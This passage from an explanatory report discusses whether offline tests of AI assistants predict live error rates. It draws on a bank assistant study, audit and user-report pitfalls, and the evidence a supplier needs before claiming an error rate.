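The most direct way to find out whether a test predicts errors in use is to audit live answers from the same systems. Stoianov and colleagues did this with three versions of their assistant. They trained one to imitate another model's conversations. In training, they rewarded the "style" version partly for matching human operators' typical replies, and the final version mainly for making claims that its sources supported.

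For the offline test, Stoianov and colleagues cut off the 500 past conversations at the customer's last message and had GPT-5.5 judge the replies. They then ran a nine-day trial that randomly assigned each customer to a version. Trained assessors reviewed 800 random conversations per version without knowing which version wrote the answers. The researchers counted a critical error only when three out of five assessors agreed.

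| Version | Offline: answers flagged by the judge | Live: conversations with a critical error | Live: answers with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 13.6% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Style | 23.5% | 2.8% | Not reported |
| Final | 8.6% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The final version did best both in the test and in use. The style version did much worse than the imitation version in the test, but their critical-error rates in use were too close to separate. The test also understated the final version's advantage over the imitation version. The imitation version's rate was 1.6 times the final version's in the test, but its rate of unsupported claims in use was about eight times as high.

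Part of the gap comes from the choice of conversations. The test used only those that the bank's old bot had passed to a human, and that bot closed 63% of conversations by itself. If the new assistant made no errors on those easier cases, the test results would imply overall error rates of about 5.0% for the imitation version and 3.2% for the final one. The first figure matches the audit, but the second is five times too high, so the choice of conversations can't explain the whole gap.

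The labelling rule probably accounts for much of the rest. The offline judge also flagged answers that broke the bank's rules, for instance by telling an invited friend how much the inviter would earn. Counting only the flags for facts from outside the sources gives offline rates of 6.0% and 0.8%, close to the audited 5.0% and 0.6%. Changing the judge from GPT-5.5 to Kimi K3 had a similar effect, with rates of 4.5% and 1.5% for all flags. With this many offline figures, it is easy to find one that fits after the audit. A company that wants to know whether its test predicts errors should write down which figure it expects to match before anyone looks at live answers.

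The offline measures of helpfulness were worse predictors of live results. A judge preferred the style version to the final version in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, because the style version's replies were more like an operator's. In live use, however, the final version closed 84.4% of conversations without a human, compared with 78.6% for the style version.

This is good evidence about one assistant, in one language, on one narrow subject. The assistant could look up records but not change them, so the results do not cover agents that take actions. Three versions are also too few to establish how closely test rates track live rates in general.

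Settling whether test results predict errors in use could require a study of perhaps ten assistants at different companies. Before release, each company would publish a predicted live error rate, reweighted by type of question. The same labellers would then use one guide to label a mixture of test answers and 1,000 random live answers per assistant, without knowing which were which. At an error rate of 5%, each live figure would have a margin of about 1.4 points. Repeating the audit after six months would show how quickly predictions go out of date. At ten minutes per answer, one round of live labelling would take a single labeller about 1,700 hours, which may be why such studies are hard to find.

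### Checking answers after release

Companies that can't predict the error rate in live use can measure it, for example by releasing the assistant in stages. Răduță and colleagues recommend testing each change first on saved cases, which eliminates most bad ideas with little effort, and then on a limited amount of live traffic. They argue that the saved cases should decide only which changes go on to the live test, because live inputs are messier.

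A staged release gives a biased result if the first users are volunteers, who are likely to be keen on the technology and quick to rephrase a failed question. Choosing the first users at random, as the bank did, avoids this bias but doesn't help with timing. For example, a trial in June will include few questions about carrying over leave. In the bank's later eight-day trial of the final version, reviewers found errors of any severity in 9.3% of the interactions they checked, compared with 12.1% of 13,615 after full release. Chance could explain most of the difference because the trial's sample was small, and Stoianov and colleagues warn that the two samples may differ in other ways. Still, a company that had promised an error rate below 10% based on the trial would have had to withdraw the promise within a month.

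Random human audits come closest to measuring the error rate in use, but people miss errors and sometimes see errors that are not there. A rule that requires three assessors to agree will leave out subtle mistakes that only one of them notices. When the bank's reviewers labelled answers for developing the judge, 26% to 30% of the flagged answers were flagged by only one reviewer. In another batch, the labelling software had garbled the currency symbols, and reviewers blamed the assistant for this in 139 of 1,025 answers. An audit also becomes less representative if the company withholds sensitive conversations, and errors may matter most in those about illness or dismissal.

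User reports cost almost nothing to collect but can give a very misleading error rate. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are ungrounded. If employees notice a fifth of the errors and report a tenth of those they notice, the company receives 10 reports and might conclude that the rate is 0.1% instead of 5%. Unreported errors are likely to be the most plausible ones, such as a wrong but reasonable deadline. Some reports will also be about correct answers that employees didn't like.

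Satisfaction scores have similar problems. When the bank replaced its old bot with the new assistant, the share of reviewed interactions with an error fell from 25.9% to 9.3%. Most of the improvement came from a drop in actions unrelated to what the customer needed, a kind of error customers would surely notice. Yet the average satisfaction score went from 4.45 to 4.38, a change small enough to be due to chance. Only about one conversation in ten received a score. A company should read every report, because each one may reveal a defect, but it shouldn't use the number of reports to estimate the number of defects.

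The company can also update its test with recent questions. If it adds only questions the assistant got wrong, the test gets harder over time, and the measured error rate rises even if the assistant stays the same. It is better to keep one set of known failures, to check that they don't return, and another set drawn at random from recent questions, to estimate the error rate. The random set still leaves out people who have stopped using the assistant. When the company replaces the random set, it should run the same version of the assistant on the old and new questions. Any difference in the error rate then comes from the questions or from chance.

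### What a claim of 2% requires

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. They divide a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task used to represent it and the metric used to score the task, and ask whether the three together justify the claims researchers make from the benchmark.

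Suppose a supplier says, "This assistant errs on 2% of answers." Each part of the sentence needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "This assistant" | The test used the same model version, system prompt, search software and documents as the assistant on sale |
| "errs" | A written definition of an error, and separate rates for different kinds |
| "2%" | The number of answers, the margin, and the labellers' or judge's own error rates |
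| "of answers" | How many questions the assistant declined |
| "errs", in the present tense | The questions are a random sample of what users ask, and the result is recent |

Published benchmarks often lack evidence that their results predict errors in use. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used statistical tests or gave any estimate of uncertainty when comparing results. Only 17% chose at least some of their questions at random from a defined set, while 27% took at least some from whatever was easy to obtain. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will handle large ones. Similarly, questions written by a policy's author may not predict how an assistant handles questions from people who have never read the policy.

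Separate rates for each kind of error matter because a single figure can hide the difference a buyer cares about. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four models on 510 contracts. Among correctly detected clauses, the models' rates of wrong content were between 50.9% and 56.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest. When invented clauses were also counted, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, 65.5%. A buyer who is worried about invented clauses would rank the models differently from one who mainly needs accurate summaries of real clauses.

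A test's scores should agree with those of other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and should not simply track something else (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these two ideas to 56 benchmarks. HalluHard argues that any test that tells a model to use only the supplied documents partly measures whether the model follows instructions, so it may not cleanly measure a tendency to hallucinate. This objection about discriminant validity is fair if the aim is to understand models. It matters much less to a company, because an employee who receives an invented deadline is equally misled whether the model ignored its instructions or misread the policy.

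A supplier with enough evidence could replace its claim with something like this: "In October, two experts labelled 1,000 randomly chosen answers that the assistant gave to staff at one insurer. They found an unsupported claim in 20 (2%, plausible range 1.3% to 3.1%), and the assistant declined to answer 12% of all questions." Another insurer with similar documents could treat the figure as a rough forecast. A hospital would have little reason to expect the same rate, and should ask for a trial on its own documents before signing a contract.
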